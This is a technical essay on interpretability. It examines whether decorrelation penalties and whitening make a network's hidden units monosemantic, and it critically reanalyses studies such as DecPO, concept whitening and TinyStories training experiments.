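A layer with one perfect detector for each concept now has two units that correlate at 0.6, and its DeCov penalty is 0.0225 instead of zero. No pair of units that encode A alone and B alone as linear functions can avoid this, because the correlation belongs to the concepts. Leaving out a constant, ZCA whitening turns the two detectors into:

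A − B/3 and B − A/3

The two concepts have equal variance, and the covariance of this pair of units, divided by that variance, is 0.6 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 0.6/9 = 0. The unit that used to detect A now outputs 1 when A occurs alone, 0.67 when both occur, and −0.33 when B occurs alone. The next layer can recover A exactly by adding a third of the second unit's output to the first's and multiplying the sum by 9/8, so training on the task does little to prevent the mixing.

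A careless measurement could make the change look like an improvement. Before whitening, the A unit's average activation is 0.8 on inputs with B and 0.2 on inputs without it, so its selectivity for B is 0.6 even though it does not depend on B. After whitening, it does depend on B, but its selectivity for B falls to 0.27, so the unit appears to have become more specific to A. To avoid this error, a researcher has to compare inputs that differ in B but not in A. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) apply this idea in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* by measuring how much information a unit gives about one concept when all the others are known.

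Energy costs treat the same layer quite differently. The faithful units cost 1, as before. The whitened pair, with offsets to keep it non-negative and the same variances, costs 1.75. Dorrell and colleagues show why correlation need not matter here. A mixed unit needs an offset large enough for the worst combination of concept values that actually occurs. If every combination of extreme values occurs, even rarely, the mixed unit pays for the worst one and separate units are cheaper. They prove this for linear layers with more units than concepts, at any correlation short of a perfect one. (Assuming linearity rules out the split codes that cause trouble when units are spare.)

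The result can reverse when one combination of concepts never occurs. Every dog is an animal, so "dog without animal" never occurs, and the output of a unit that computes animal minus dog is never negative and needs no offset. If the three remaining combinations are equally common, the condition that Dorrell and colleagues derive for separate units fails, and the layer that uses the least energy contains at least one mixed unit. Nested concepts are common, so even the energy rule does not guarantee one concept per unit.

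Their experiments support the emphasis on range. In one dataset, removing a single data point switched the best linear layer from separate units to mixed ones. They also trained a ReLU network to output which region of an image contained a lit pixel and the pixel's position within that region. Removing extreme combinations of the two outputs mixed the hidden units much more than adding a similar amount of statistical dependence while keeping those combinations.

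### More concepts than units

Some mixing is unavoidable under superposition. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as a trade-off in how a limited number of dimensions is divided among concepts. Decorrelation cannot add dimensions, and the layer's units may already be uncorrelated.

One example is the pentagon in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where two units represent five concepts. If the concepts are independent and have equal variance, the covariance of the two units is proportional to the sum of cos θ × sin θ over the angles θ of the five directions, which is zero. The two units also have equal variance, so the layer is already white up to a constant factor, but its units are still polysemantic.

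In other layers, decorrelation would make the concepts harder to tell apart. Suppose three concepts A, B and C each occur in 10% of inputs and never together. A layer with two units could activate unit 1 for A, unit 2 for B, and both for C. Each concept then has a distinct pattern, but the units correlate at about 0.38 because both respond to C. Reducing unit 2's response to C from 1 to 0.25 would remove the correlation, but both units would still respond to two concepts. The pattern for C would also become (1, 0.25), which is much closer to A's pattern of (1, 0), so a small amount of noise could confuse the two.

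### Equal loss, different units

The theorems above describe the best possible network, but training may settle on another. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied this with 512 artificial features, each present in one input in 64. They randomly compressed the features into 64 numbers and trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recover the originals. Because they had made the features, they could check each unit directly. They divided each unit's largest response to any one feature by the sum of its responses to all features, and counted the unit as monosemantic if the result exceeded 0.999.

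Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic units. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic unit each and five had two. At low rates, many units responded to a large share of the features. Cogswell and colleagues reported only loss or accuracy for DeCov, and those measures could not distinguish such networks.

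The more monosemantic networks had more negative biases (the constants added before the ReLU), so Jermyn and colleagues started training with all biases near −1 and let them decay slowly. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, about as monosemantic as those trained with the best L1 penalty on activations. They did not test a decorrelation penalty. Some mixing remained, since 65 units (close to the number of input dimensions, 64) still responded to most features. When so many features occurred at once that the 64 input dimensions could no longer separate them, monosemantic units almost disappeared.

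When two monosemantic units respond to the same feature, their activations probably correlate. Jermyn and colleagues found that such units were not redundant, because together they helped the network distinguish the feature's real presence from interference by other features. A penalty that decorrelated them could remove this useful division of labour, even though both units are already easy to label.

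Units can also become polysemantic by accident. Lecomte and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that random starting weights can favour the same unit for several features, and that training can then strengthen the overlap even with enough units for every feature. They trace the effect to regularisation and noise in the activations. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), they derive a constant fraction of such collisions even when units outnumber features.

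Features can easily end up sharing a unit by chance. If each of n features is initially tied most strongly to one of m units, chosen at random, about n²/(2m) pairs of features will share a unit on average. For 512 features and 1,024 units, that is 128 pairs, and reducing it to one would take roughly 131,000 units. Training may separate many of these pairs, especially when the features often occur together and sharing a unit causes errors. The theoretical results come from simplified models, so it remains unknown what share of the polysemantic units in large networks began this way.

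Polysemantic responses alone do not show whether a layer represents more features than it has units or whether features ended up sharing units by chance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that claiming superposition requires evidence that more features can be recovered from the layer than it has units, which unit labels cannot provide.

If two independent concepts happen to share a unit, decorrelation does not separate them. Suppose concepts A, B and C are independent, unit 1 responds to A and B, unit 2 responds to C, and unit 3 is idle. Every covariance between units is then zero, so the DeCov penalty has zero gradient with respect to every activation and does not move B to the idle unit.

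## Experiments that train with a decorrelation penalty

A decorrelation penalty does not itself favour unmixed units, but it could still help in practice because the task or the activation function might favour them. Two experiments on language models test this most directly, and their conclusions conflict. In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) added a decorrelation penalty while fine-tuning Llama models and concluded that it makes units more monosemantic. (This is not the Yan group that imagined the chest X-ray model.) *Training for Interpretability*, a Substack essay by a single researcher who trained small models on children's stories, reports that penalising unit correlation made units more polysemantic.

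The conflict is smaller than it looks, because only the essay scored individual units.

### A penalty added to preference training

Yan and colleagues started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The loss for each pair is:

−log σ(β × [log(p_w / r_w) − log(p_l / r_l)])

Here p_w and p_l are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and rejected responses, r_w and r_l are the probabilities under a fixed reference model, β sets the scale, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, without limit, so DPO tends to overfit when there are few pairs. Yan and colleagues added a term for the activations z of one chosen layer:

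0.0001 × ‖zzᵀ − I‖²

They call the combination DecPO and used it to train the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, as well as Llama 3 8B Instruct. The models had to continue toxic prompts without adding toxicity, reframe negative thoughts positively, or avoid sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-3.5 judged whether each response passed. The table gives the percentage that did, and includes results for an L1 penalty on activations for comparison.

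| Model | Task | DPO | DPO + L1 | DecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | Toxicity | 44.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 base | Reframing | 45.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama 2 base | Sycophancy | 11.1 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama 2 chat | Toxicity | 30.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 2 chat | Reframing | 69.5 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama 2 chat | Sycophancy | 68.0 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Toxicity | 56.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
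| Llama 3 Instruct | Reframing | 78.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Sycophancy | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

DecPO beat plain DPO in all nine comparisons. It beat the L1 penalty in eight, although Yan and colleagues claim all nine. Some of the gaps may amount to very few responses. Every sycophancy score for Llama 2 base and Llama 3 is a multiple of 1/45, which suggests a test set of 45 items. If so, Llama 3 passed two more items with DecPO than with DPO. The results also depended heavily on which layer received the penalty, with middle layers working best for toxicity and very early ones for reframing. If Yan and colleagues picked the layer by its test score, their table overstates the benefit.

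Still, the pattern is fairly consistent, and a simple explanation is that the penalty reduces overfitting. DecPO slowed the overfitting that Yan and colleagues saw in plain DPO, much as DeCov narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy in image classifiers. A penalty can reduce overfitting without making any unit easier to label.

### What Yan and colleagues measured inside the models

Their main internal measure, which they call feature decorrelation, is one minus the cosine similarity between the activations that different inputs produce. They computed it on 1,000 texts from each dataset. It measures how much activations differ between inputs, not the correlation between units that makes labelling and probing ambiguous.

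This measure cannot detect monosemanticity. Rotating a layer's activations changes what every unit responds to, but not the angle between the activations for any two inputs. A layer with one concept per unit therefore gets the same score as a rotated version whose units mix concepts. DecPO scored higher than DPO, especially late in training, but that result gives no information about individual units.

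The penalty is ambiguous as printed. If each column of z holds the activations for one input, zzᵀ compares units, and if each row does, it compares inputs. Yan and colleagues describe the term as one used in self-supervised learning to stop a representation's dimensions from collapsing, which suggests that it compares units. But they don't report the correlations between units before and after training, so we don't know whether the penalty reduced them.

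They also used the variance across a layer's dimensions as a proxy for sparsity, reasoning that variance is high when an input activates only a few dimensions. DecPO raised this variance above DPO's in the deeper layers of both models they show. But variance is a poor measure of sparsity. The activations (0, 0, 0, 4) have a variance of 3, while (3, −3, 3, −3), where every unit is active, have a variance of 9. Doubling all activations also quadruples the variance without switching any unit off. And a sparse unit can still respond to two rare, unrelated concepts, so sparsity doesn't guarantee that a unit represents only one.

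The closest evidence to a label is Yan and colleagues' list of words for the most prominent dimensions in five layers. They made the list by passing the dimensions' weights through the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into words. In the toxicity model, the words for layer 0 are fragments such as "irect" and "gex", while those for layer 32 include "killed", "destroyed", "attacked" and "hurt". In the reframing model, the words for layer 32 include emotional ones such as "grateful" and "angry".

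Yan and colleagues show these lists only for models trained with DecPO, not for the original model or for plain DPO. Any Llama model would probably show more recognisable words in its last layers, because those layers write almost directly into the final word predictions. They also cite earlier work that found dimensions linked to toxicity in GPT-2 after ordinary DPO. So the lists are not evidence that the penalty made units more monosemantic. The paper's limitations section describes much of the analysis as ad hoc.

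### The argument from decorrelation to monosemanticity

Yan and colleagues also offer a derivation. They begin with a measure of superposition that Elhage and colleagues used in a linear toy model, the sum of (W_i · W_j)² over different weight vectors. When it is zero, WᵀW is a diagonal matrix D. They then write a layer's activations as Z = WX, where each column of X is one input, assume that XᵀX = I, and conclude:

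ZᵀZ = XᵀWᵀWX = D

The last step doesn't hold in general. Replacing WᵀW with D gives XᵀDX, which equals D only in special cases, such as when D's diagonal entries are all equal or when each input contains a single concept of its own.

A layer of two units provides a counterexample to the derivation. Unit 1 outputs the first concept's value and unit 2 outputs twice the second concept's value, so both are perfectly monosemantic and D has 1 and 4 on its diagonal. The inputs (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) are perpendicular and have length 1, as the derivation requires. Their activations are (0.71, 1.41) and (−0.71, 1.41), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The layer's feature decorrelation is therefore 0.4, but the derivation implies it should be 1.

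A more basic problem is that WᵀW compares the directions assigned to different concepts, whereas correlations between units depend on ZZᵀ. For independent concepts of equal variance, ZZᵀ is proportional to WWᵀ once the activations are centred. As the pentagon example showed, WWᵀ can be diagonal while five concepts share two units. A diagonal WᵀW doesn't ensure that each unit represents one concept either, because W could be a rotation that mixes the concepts.

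So the derivation does not establish decorrelation as a proxy for monosemanticity. Yan and colleagues also argue that the proxy is valid because decorrelation and the variance measure rose together under DecPO. But neither quantity measures whether a unit responds to one concept, so their rising together doesn't support the proxy.

### Does monosemanticity help or hurt performance?

Yan and colleagues were partly replying to *Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023), which proposed suppressing monosemantic units to improve performance, because such units seem rarer and less important in larger models. In the Pythia family of language models, switching off a unit that responds to French raised the loss on French text less in a model with 6.9 billion parameters than in one with 70 million. However, this could also happen if the larger model has several units for French.

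To find units to suppress during training, Wang and colleagues score each activation by how unusual it is for that unit:

score = (activation − unit's mean)² ÷ unit's variance

This score measures rarity more than monosemanticity. A unit that outputs 1 for a concept present in 1% of inputs, and 0 otherwise, scores 99 whenever it fires. A unit that fires for two unrelated concepts, each present in 0.5% of inputs, also scores 99. A unit that perfectly detects a concept present in half of all inputs scores only 1.

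Wang and colleagues suppress the selected units by replacing each activation with the unit's mean. Doing this by only adding a constant can backfire, because training then compensates for the missing signal by moving the original activation even further from the mean. They therefore reverse the activation's sign before adding the constant, so that training moves the original activation closer to the mean.

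The benefits were small. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the language model BERT's average score rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or 80.5 after tuning. The largest of three image models had 85.1% accuracy on ImageNet with and without the untuned method. The simpler constant method also gave 85.1% on that model, although Wang and colleagues found that it increased the monosemanticity score while their method decreased it. If monosemanticity substantially reduced performance, the two methods should have moved accuracy in different directions.

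Yan and colleagues objected that the score had no experimental validation and that monosemanticity does not fall steadily with model size. The GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters appeared more monosemantic than the one with 355 million, while the related GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion, appeared less monosemantic than all three. But the objection about size also rests on a proxy, the product of each unit's bias and the size of its incoming weights. Gurnee and colleagues, who proposed the formula, took a more negative product to indicate more concepts in superposition. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, however, the more monosemantic networks had more negative biases, so it is unclear what the GPT-2 comparison shows about real units.

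In the follow-up *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) accepted that the score needed validation. They used sparse probes to select the ten most monosemantic units in each Pythia model. These units scored much higher when the matching concept was present than when it was absent, and they also scored higher than randomly chosen units. This supports the score as a rough filter. However, the comparison with random units does not test whether the score rejects units that fire rarely but respond to several concepts.

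They then trained Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters for a tenth of the usual number of steps, with a penalty on the highest-scoring 2% of units in two middle layers. Accuracy on three question-answering tests was about 2% higher on average than that of the unpenalised models. It was higher in 17 of 18 comparisons, but many of the gains were less than one percentage point.

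One group reports performance gains from a penalty meant to encourage monosemantic units, and the other reports gains from discouraging them. Both could be right if the penalties mainly act as regularisers. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) supports encouraging monosemanticity, reporting that monosemantic features are more robust to noisy inputs, wrong training labels and unfamiliar data. These results don't establish whether a decorrelation penalty makes units easier to label.

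### Training on TinyStories

*Training for Interpretability* tests the question much more directly, though on a far smaller scale. Its author trained six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model trained for 50,000 steps with the same settings except for the change being tested. One change was a penalty on the correlation between units' activations.

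At a penalty weight of 0.01, unit correlation fell by about 40%, but the average polysemanticity score rose by about 15%. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next word (lower is better), rose by about 1.5 from a baseline of 19.8.

The author compared this with an L1 penalty that discouraged large activations, a penalty on the polysemanticity score itself, and top-k gating, which kept only the most active 10% of units in each layer for any input and set the rest to zero. The author also judged 20 randomly chosen units from each configuration by hand, looking at the ten examples that activated each unit most. The table shows the settings for which the essay gives the main results.

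| Training change | Change in polysemanticity score | Perplexity | Monosemantic by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.8 | 5 of 20 |
| Penalty on unit correlation | +15% | about 21.3 | 4 of 20 |
| Penalty on the score itself | −20% | about 20.3 | 7 of 20 |
| L1 penalty | −5% | about 22.8 | not reported |
| Top-k gating | −30% | about 20.5 | 9 of 20 |

The polysemanticity score is an entropy. It sorts the contexts in which a unit is active into semantic categories and measures how evenly the unit's activity is spread among them. With p_k as category k's share of the activity, the standard formula is:

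entropy = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

A unit that is active only for animals scores 0. A unit whose activity is split equally among four categories scores 2, and one with 70% of its activity in one category and 10% in each of the other three scores about 1.36.

The score depends on the categories, which the essay does not list. If they were animals, clothes, food and toys, a unit that responds only to red things would look polysemantic, and a unit that responds to both frogs and horses would look perfectly specialised. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes a related problem with standard metrics, which count a unit as polysemantic when it responds to both a financial bank and a river bank, though it may be responding only to the word. Most of the apparent superposition in that paper's tests came from shared word forms.

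Entropy also changes when a unit becomes active more often, even if its preferences stay the same. Suppose a unit's total activation is 4 for one category and 0 for three others, with equal numbers of inputs in each, so its entropy is 0. Adding a constant to its activation could raise the totals to 5, 1, 1 and 1. This would increase the entropy to about 1.55 without changing the unit's top examples or its correlation with any other unit. A correlation penalty does not penalize constant activity, so it could allow this change, and part of the 15% rise may reflect background activity.

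The hand check avoids this problem by using only the strongest examples, but with 20 units per model it is far too small to confirm the rise. The baseline and the correlation penalty differ by only one monosemantic unit (25% against 20%). Even the result for top-k gating, nine monosemantic units against five in the baseline, is weak evidence, because samples of this size would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time if the two models had the same true proportion.

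The essay also acknowledges "single training runs per configuration", so its results don't show how much the score would vary between runs that differ only in their random seed. That variation could be large, since Lecomte and colleagues found that random starting weights can determine which concepts share a unit.

The author explains the result by arguing that a correlation penalty stops units from overlapping but doesn't reduce the number of concepts they have to represent. This fits the theory above but does not explain why polysemanticity should increase. One plausible reason is that concepts in stories occur together. Faithful detectors for "princess" and "castle" would correlate, and a penalty could make each subtract a little of the other, as whitening did to the detectors of A and B above. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the increase may be due to chance.

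### Sparsity in the same experiment

Top-k gating did best in the TinyStories experiment, cutting the score by about 30% while raising perplexity by 0.7. The author's explanation is that top-k gating, unlike a correlation penalty, makes units compete to be active, which gives a unit that responds strongly to a narrow set of contexts an advantage over one that responds weakly to many.

About 35% of the units under top-k gating never activated on the validation data, and the essay doesn't say how they enter the average polysemanticity score. If each dead unit counts as having zero entropy, these units alone could lower the average by about 35%, more than the whole reported improvement, even if the surviving units were no more specialised than before. Gating also removes weak activations, which lowers entropy in the same way that adding a constant raises it. The hand check is weak evidence that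 these two effects don't explain the whole improvement.

Dead units also make claims of absence harder to support. The author notes that a unit silent on all the validation stories might still respond to some other kind of text.

The L1 penalty reduced the share of active units per input from about 85% to 60%, but it worsened perplexity by 3 and lowered the polysemanticity score by only 5%. Jermyn and colleagues had found an L1 penalty much more effective in their toy networks, so its usefulness may depend on the setting and on the penalty's strength. The author tried only two penalty weights. Penalizing the polysemanticity score directly did better, but the 20% drop is less impressive because the model was trained to lower that score.

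These preliminary results give a plausible example of correlation and polysemanticity moving in opposite directions, which is reason enough not to use one as a substitute for the other. They do not reliably estimate how much harm a correlation penalty does, or show that it would do harm in a larger model.

### Other penalties, other objects

Few experiments seem to have penalised correlation between units' activations and then scored the units' labels. The nearest published comparison is *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which penalises overlap between the weights of an image network's filters and then applies Network Dissection. At every layer tested, more channels in the penalised network than in an ordinary ResNet34 matched a concept with an IoU of at least 0.04, and the penalised network's labels covered a more even mix of concepts.

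This result is encouraging, and it comes from an established method for scoring labels. As with OrthoReg, though, the penalty acts on weights, so we can't attribute the result to lower unit correlation without measuring that correlation. The number of channels above such a low threshold is also weak evidence of how completely each label describes its channel. A channel could pass the test for dogs while responding just as strongly to something else.

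Other researchers apply similar penalties to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that takes a layer's activations x and tries to rebuild them from a much larger set of units, called latents, of which only a few may be active at once:

h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The vector h holds the latents' activations, and σ is now a non-linear function such as the ReLU. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping h sparse, in the hope that each latent will stand for one concept even when the original units don't.

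Sparsity causes its own problems. In absorption, a latent for words that start with E may not activate on "elephant" because a more specific latent for that word activates instead. In composition, "red" and "square" merge into a single latent for red squares. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) try to reduce both by penalising latents whose directions are too similar. At each training step, they divide the latents at random into groups of 8,192 and find each latent's highest cosine similarity to another latent in its group. The penalty is the average of the squares of these similarities.

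Korznikov and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, using 65,536 latents. With 70 latents active on average, absorption was 65% lower and composition 15% lower than in a standard SAE. About 9% of the new SAE's latents had no close counterpart in the standard one, while 1.5% of the standard SAE's latents had none in the new one. The benefits also appeared in a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3, although an existing alternative, the Matryoshka SAE, had even less absorption in both.

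The penalty changed which concepts the latents captured, but it did not make their labels more accurate. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe 1,000 latents and then predict from the descriptions which new words would activate them. The scores were comparable to those of the other SAEs. Probes restricted to a few latents also performed about as well as they did on the other SAEs.

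Even a clear improvement would not show that decorrelation helps a network's own units. The SAE is trained on the activations of a finished model and does not change the model's units. Its sparsity constraint already favours selective latents, whereas a decorrelation penalty alone does not. The extra penalty also compares the latents' directions, not their activations across inputs.

Reducing overlap between directions can increase correlation between activations. Suppose 10 words in 100 start with E, including "elephant". With absorption, the E latent fires for the other nine words and the elephant latent fires for "elephant", giving a correlation of about −0.03. Without absorption, the E latent fires for all ten, and the correlation rises to about 0.30. This is better for interpretation because the label "starts with E" is now correct every time, but a penalty on the correlation between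 activations would favour absorption.

A model can have orthogonal feature directions without losing much accuracy. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalised overlap between feature directions in a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter language model, and accuracy stayed about the same as the penalty grew stronger. The directions overlapped more without the penalty, so training alone does not appear to make them orthogonal. But some of that overlap may be meaningful. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) acknowledges that less overlap reduces side effects when a researcher alters one feature, but suggests that forcing related concepts apart could distort them.

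## Experiments that whiten a layer

Whitening removes correlations between units, at least on the data used to calculate it, whereas a penalty lowers them only as far as the task allows. Whitening should therefore be a better test of whether uncorrelated units are easier to interpret. Of the methods below, only concept whitening has scores for a network's own hidden units. The other studies score maps of important pixels or the units of a separate autoencoder.

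### How concept whitening works

Whitened activations stay white under any rotation, which is why plain whitening cannot give a unit a meaning. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, use labelled examples to choose the rotation. Their module replaces one batch-normalisation layer of an image network and computes:

new activations = Qᵀ W (z − μ)

Here z holds the activations of the layer's channels, μ their means, W the ZCA whitening matrix and Q a rotation. The researcher picks a few concepts, collects example images of each, and assigns each concept to one of the new units. Training then alternates between two steps:

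1. Hold Q fixed and train the rest of the network on its ordinary task, updating μ and W as the activations change.
2. After every 20 batches, hold everything else fixed and run the concept examples through the network. Adjust Q to raise each assigned unit's average activation on the examples of its own concept, added up over the concepts.

ZCA whitening avoids a problem with PCA whitening, which orders its new units by variance. *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (2018) points out that two directions of similar variance can swap places between batches, so "unit 1" would keep representing different directions during training.

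The two-unit example from the DeCov calculation shows how labels help find a rotation that separates A and B. ZCA whitening turned the units into 1.79A − 0.89B and 0.89A + 1.79B, both mixtures. The centred activations average 0.89 and 0.45 on inputs that contain A, and −0.45 and 0.89 on inputs that contain B. These two directions are perpendicular, so a rotation of about 27 degrees can align one unit with each, and the units become 2A and 2B.

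The concept examples need not come from the main task's data. Chen and colleagues trained networks to recognise scenes in Places365, a large collection of photographs of places. They took their concepts from MS COCO, whose annotators had marked 80 kinds of object, and used crops of those objects as examples.

### Accuracy and purity

Whitening one layer barely reduced accuracy. The table gives the percentage of test scenes that each network classified correctly, averaged over five runs with three concepts each.

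| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

The whitened networks started from the trained originals and were trained for one more pass through the data, which may have helped them slightly. Using nine concepts instead of three lowered accuracy by less than half a point. In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021), by contrast, concept whitening raised accuracy from 73.0% to 84.0% in a model that predicts a person's intentions, though with some of the concepts left out, the whitened model did worse than the one without whitening.

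Chen and colleagues measured purity by AUC, the chance that a random image of the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random image of something else. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With the module in the sixteenth layer of ResNet18, the units for "airplane", "bed" and "person" scored 0.99, 0.91 and 0.97. With it in the second layer, they scored 0.82, 0.69 and 0.76.

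The labels assigned to those second-layer units can be poor descriptions of what the units detect. The images that most activated the "airplane" unit had a white or grey object against a blue background, and the "bed" unit responded most to warm colours. The researcher chose the labels before training, and when a layer is too early in the network to recognise an airplane, its "airplane" unit responds to the closest feature the layer can detect.

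Across 14 concepts, concept whitening generally had a higher AUC than the best single unit in an ordinary network. This is the most important comparison here, and it was fair, even generous to the ordinary network, because Chen and colleagues searched all of its units for the best match to each concept. The result is useful but unsurprising, since the concept-whitening units were trained to detect these concepts and the ordinary units were not.

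Concept whitening also generally beat two methods for finding a concept's direction in an already trained network. Those methods learned to distinguish object crops from randomly chosen scenes, but were tested on distinguishing crops of one object from crops of 79 other objects. This mismatch may explain some of the gap.

### What whitening adds and what the labels add

Chen and colleagues tried to distinguish the effect of whitening from that of the concept labels by training a network with labels but no whitening. They kept batch normalisation and added a loss that trained the first few units to classify the concepts. They then divided the average cosine similarity between activations for images of different concepts by the similarity for images of the same concept. A lower ratio means the concepts are better separated.

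| Sixteenth layer of ResNet18 | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 0.94 |
| Batch normalisation and concept labels | 0.85 |
| Concept whitening | 0.35 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that whitening is crucial for representing pure concepts. Whitening clearly accounts for most of the change in the ratio. But rotation doesn't affect the ratio, just as it doesn't affect the feature-decorrelation score used for DecPO, so the ratio doesn't measure whether the concepts' directions coincide with units. The AUC does depend on the rotation, but they report no AUC for a layer whitened without labels.

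For a single concept, part of the answer can be derived algebraically. Suppose the labelled examples are a random sample of the training inputs that contain the concept. The best choice of Q then points the assigned unit along the average whitened activation of those examples, which is also the direction a least-squares linear probe finds in a whitened layer. The labels therefore determine the unit's direction, and whitening ensures that every other unit, being perpendicular to it, has zero correlation with the concept. The new unit detects the concept no better than a linear probe on the old layer would, but the concept now has its own unit, which the following layers receive directly as input.

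This result does not hold when two labelled concepts occur together. Whitened units cannot faithfully detect both concepts in the earlier pair, which have a correlation of 0.6. If each example set is a random sample of inputs with that concept, the best rotation gives exactly the units that ZCA gave before, proportional to A − B/3 and B − A/3. Each unit still mixes the two concepts, even though both are labelled correctly.

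The AUC would not show this either. The first unit subtracts a third of B, but its activation is still higher for every input with A than for any input without A, so its AUC for A is a perfect 1.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strong a requirement for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest giving each general topic a group of units that may correlate with each other but not with units outside the group. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses nested concepts, such as "apple" and "Melrose", a variety of apple. Its method trains the rotation so that images of the broader concept also activate the units of the narrower ones, and adds a loss that keeps varieties of the same fruit closer together than unrelated ones. This suits real categories better,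 but each concept is no longer meant to activate only its own unit.

Whitening can produce readable axes without concept labels if something else in the model distinguishes one direction from another. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) whitens the outputs of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and chooses the rotation using how strongly image and text directions interact. In a test on CIFAR-100, the resulting axes corresponded to animals, vehicles, plants and food, but axes stayed partly mixed when their interaction strengths were too close. The categories were also broad, and the method transforms a finished model's outputs without changing its hidden units.

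### The units without labels

Concept whitening labels very few units. In a study of skin lesions, Chen and colleagues whitened a layer of 512 units and assigned one unit to "age under 20" and another to "size 10 mm or more". The alignment score depends only on those two, so rotating the other 510 among themselves would change what each one responds to without affecting the score or the whitening. Training on the diagnosis may favour some rotations over others, but nothing requires an unlabelled unit to represent one concept.

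The network can still rely heavily on the unlabelled units. Chen and colleagues measured each unit's importance by shuffling its activations between images and dividing the new loss by the old one. The age unit scored about 1, so shuffling it made almost no difference. The size unit was more important than roughly three quarters of the layer. Unit 76, which had no label, was the most important.

Chen and colleagues looked at the ten images that activated unit 76 most and found that it seemed to respond to the borders of lesions. The guess is plausible, since doctors use irregular borders to detect melanoma, and they offer it only as an idea for a future labelled unit. But it is based on top-activating images, like the BERT labels that changed with the dataset, and whitening doesn't make such a label more reliable.

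The age result also does not prove that the network does not use age. Another unit could carry information about age without correlating with it, for example by responding to both very young and very old patients. Shuffling the age unit would leave that information intact.

### Tests of purity by other researchers

A high AUC shows that a unit detects its own concept, but the unit may also detect others. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found this problem in concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of named concepts and base their answer on those predictions. Each unit had its highest AUC for its own concept, but it also had an AUC above 0.6 for every other concept. A unit that detected only its own concept would have scored about 0.5 on the others.

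Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, turned this observation into a score and applied it to concept whitening. They train a small non-linear network to predict each concept from each labelled unit, and record the AUC for every pair. They then do the same using the true concept labels in place of the activations. If "dog" and "leash" often occur together, the true label "dog" already partly predicts "leash", so a dog unit that predicts "leash" equally well is not penalised. The impurity score measures how much the two sets of AUCs differ. It is 0 when each unit predicts the other concepts exactly as well as its own true label does, and it cannot exceed 1.

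Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the impurity score on artificial units that output between 0.95 and 1 when their concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 when it was absent. In one version, the exact value within the range was random. In the other, it encoded whether each of the four other concepts was present. The units in both versions detected their own concepts perfectly, and several standard measures differed little between the versions, but the impurity score was 4.7% for the first and 22.6% for the second.

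The best independent evidence on concept whitening is unfavourable. On artificial datasets with known concepts, the labelled units from concept whitening were at least as impure as those of methods that used no concept labels. Concept bottleneck models, which also use labels, were consistently the purest. Whitening removes only linear relations between units, so a flexible classifier can still recover one concept from another concept's unit.

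The result is limited because the image datasets had only five or six concepts each, and a classifier may recover information that the rest of the network never uses. But impurity can have practical consequences. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared two bottleneck models of similar accuracy and replaced some of their concept predictions with values representing the correct answers. The purer model became more accurate, while the less pure one became considerably less accurate, presumably because the replacements erased other information that its units carried.

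### SaliencyDecor

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect a network's answer, usually by measuring how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) argue in *SaliencyDecor* that correlated hidden units spread this signal over redundant features and blur the map. During training, they divide a layer into groups of 64 units and ZCA-whiten each group. They also add a small decorrelation penalty and penalise the network if its prediction changes when they mask the least salient 25% of the input.

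Whitening in groups doesn't remove correlations between units in different groups, and in a layer of 512 units, only about 12% of pairs fall within the same group. In the version for vision transformers, the classifier doesn't use the whitened activations, which serve only to calculate the penalty.

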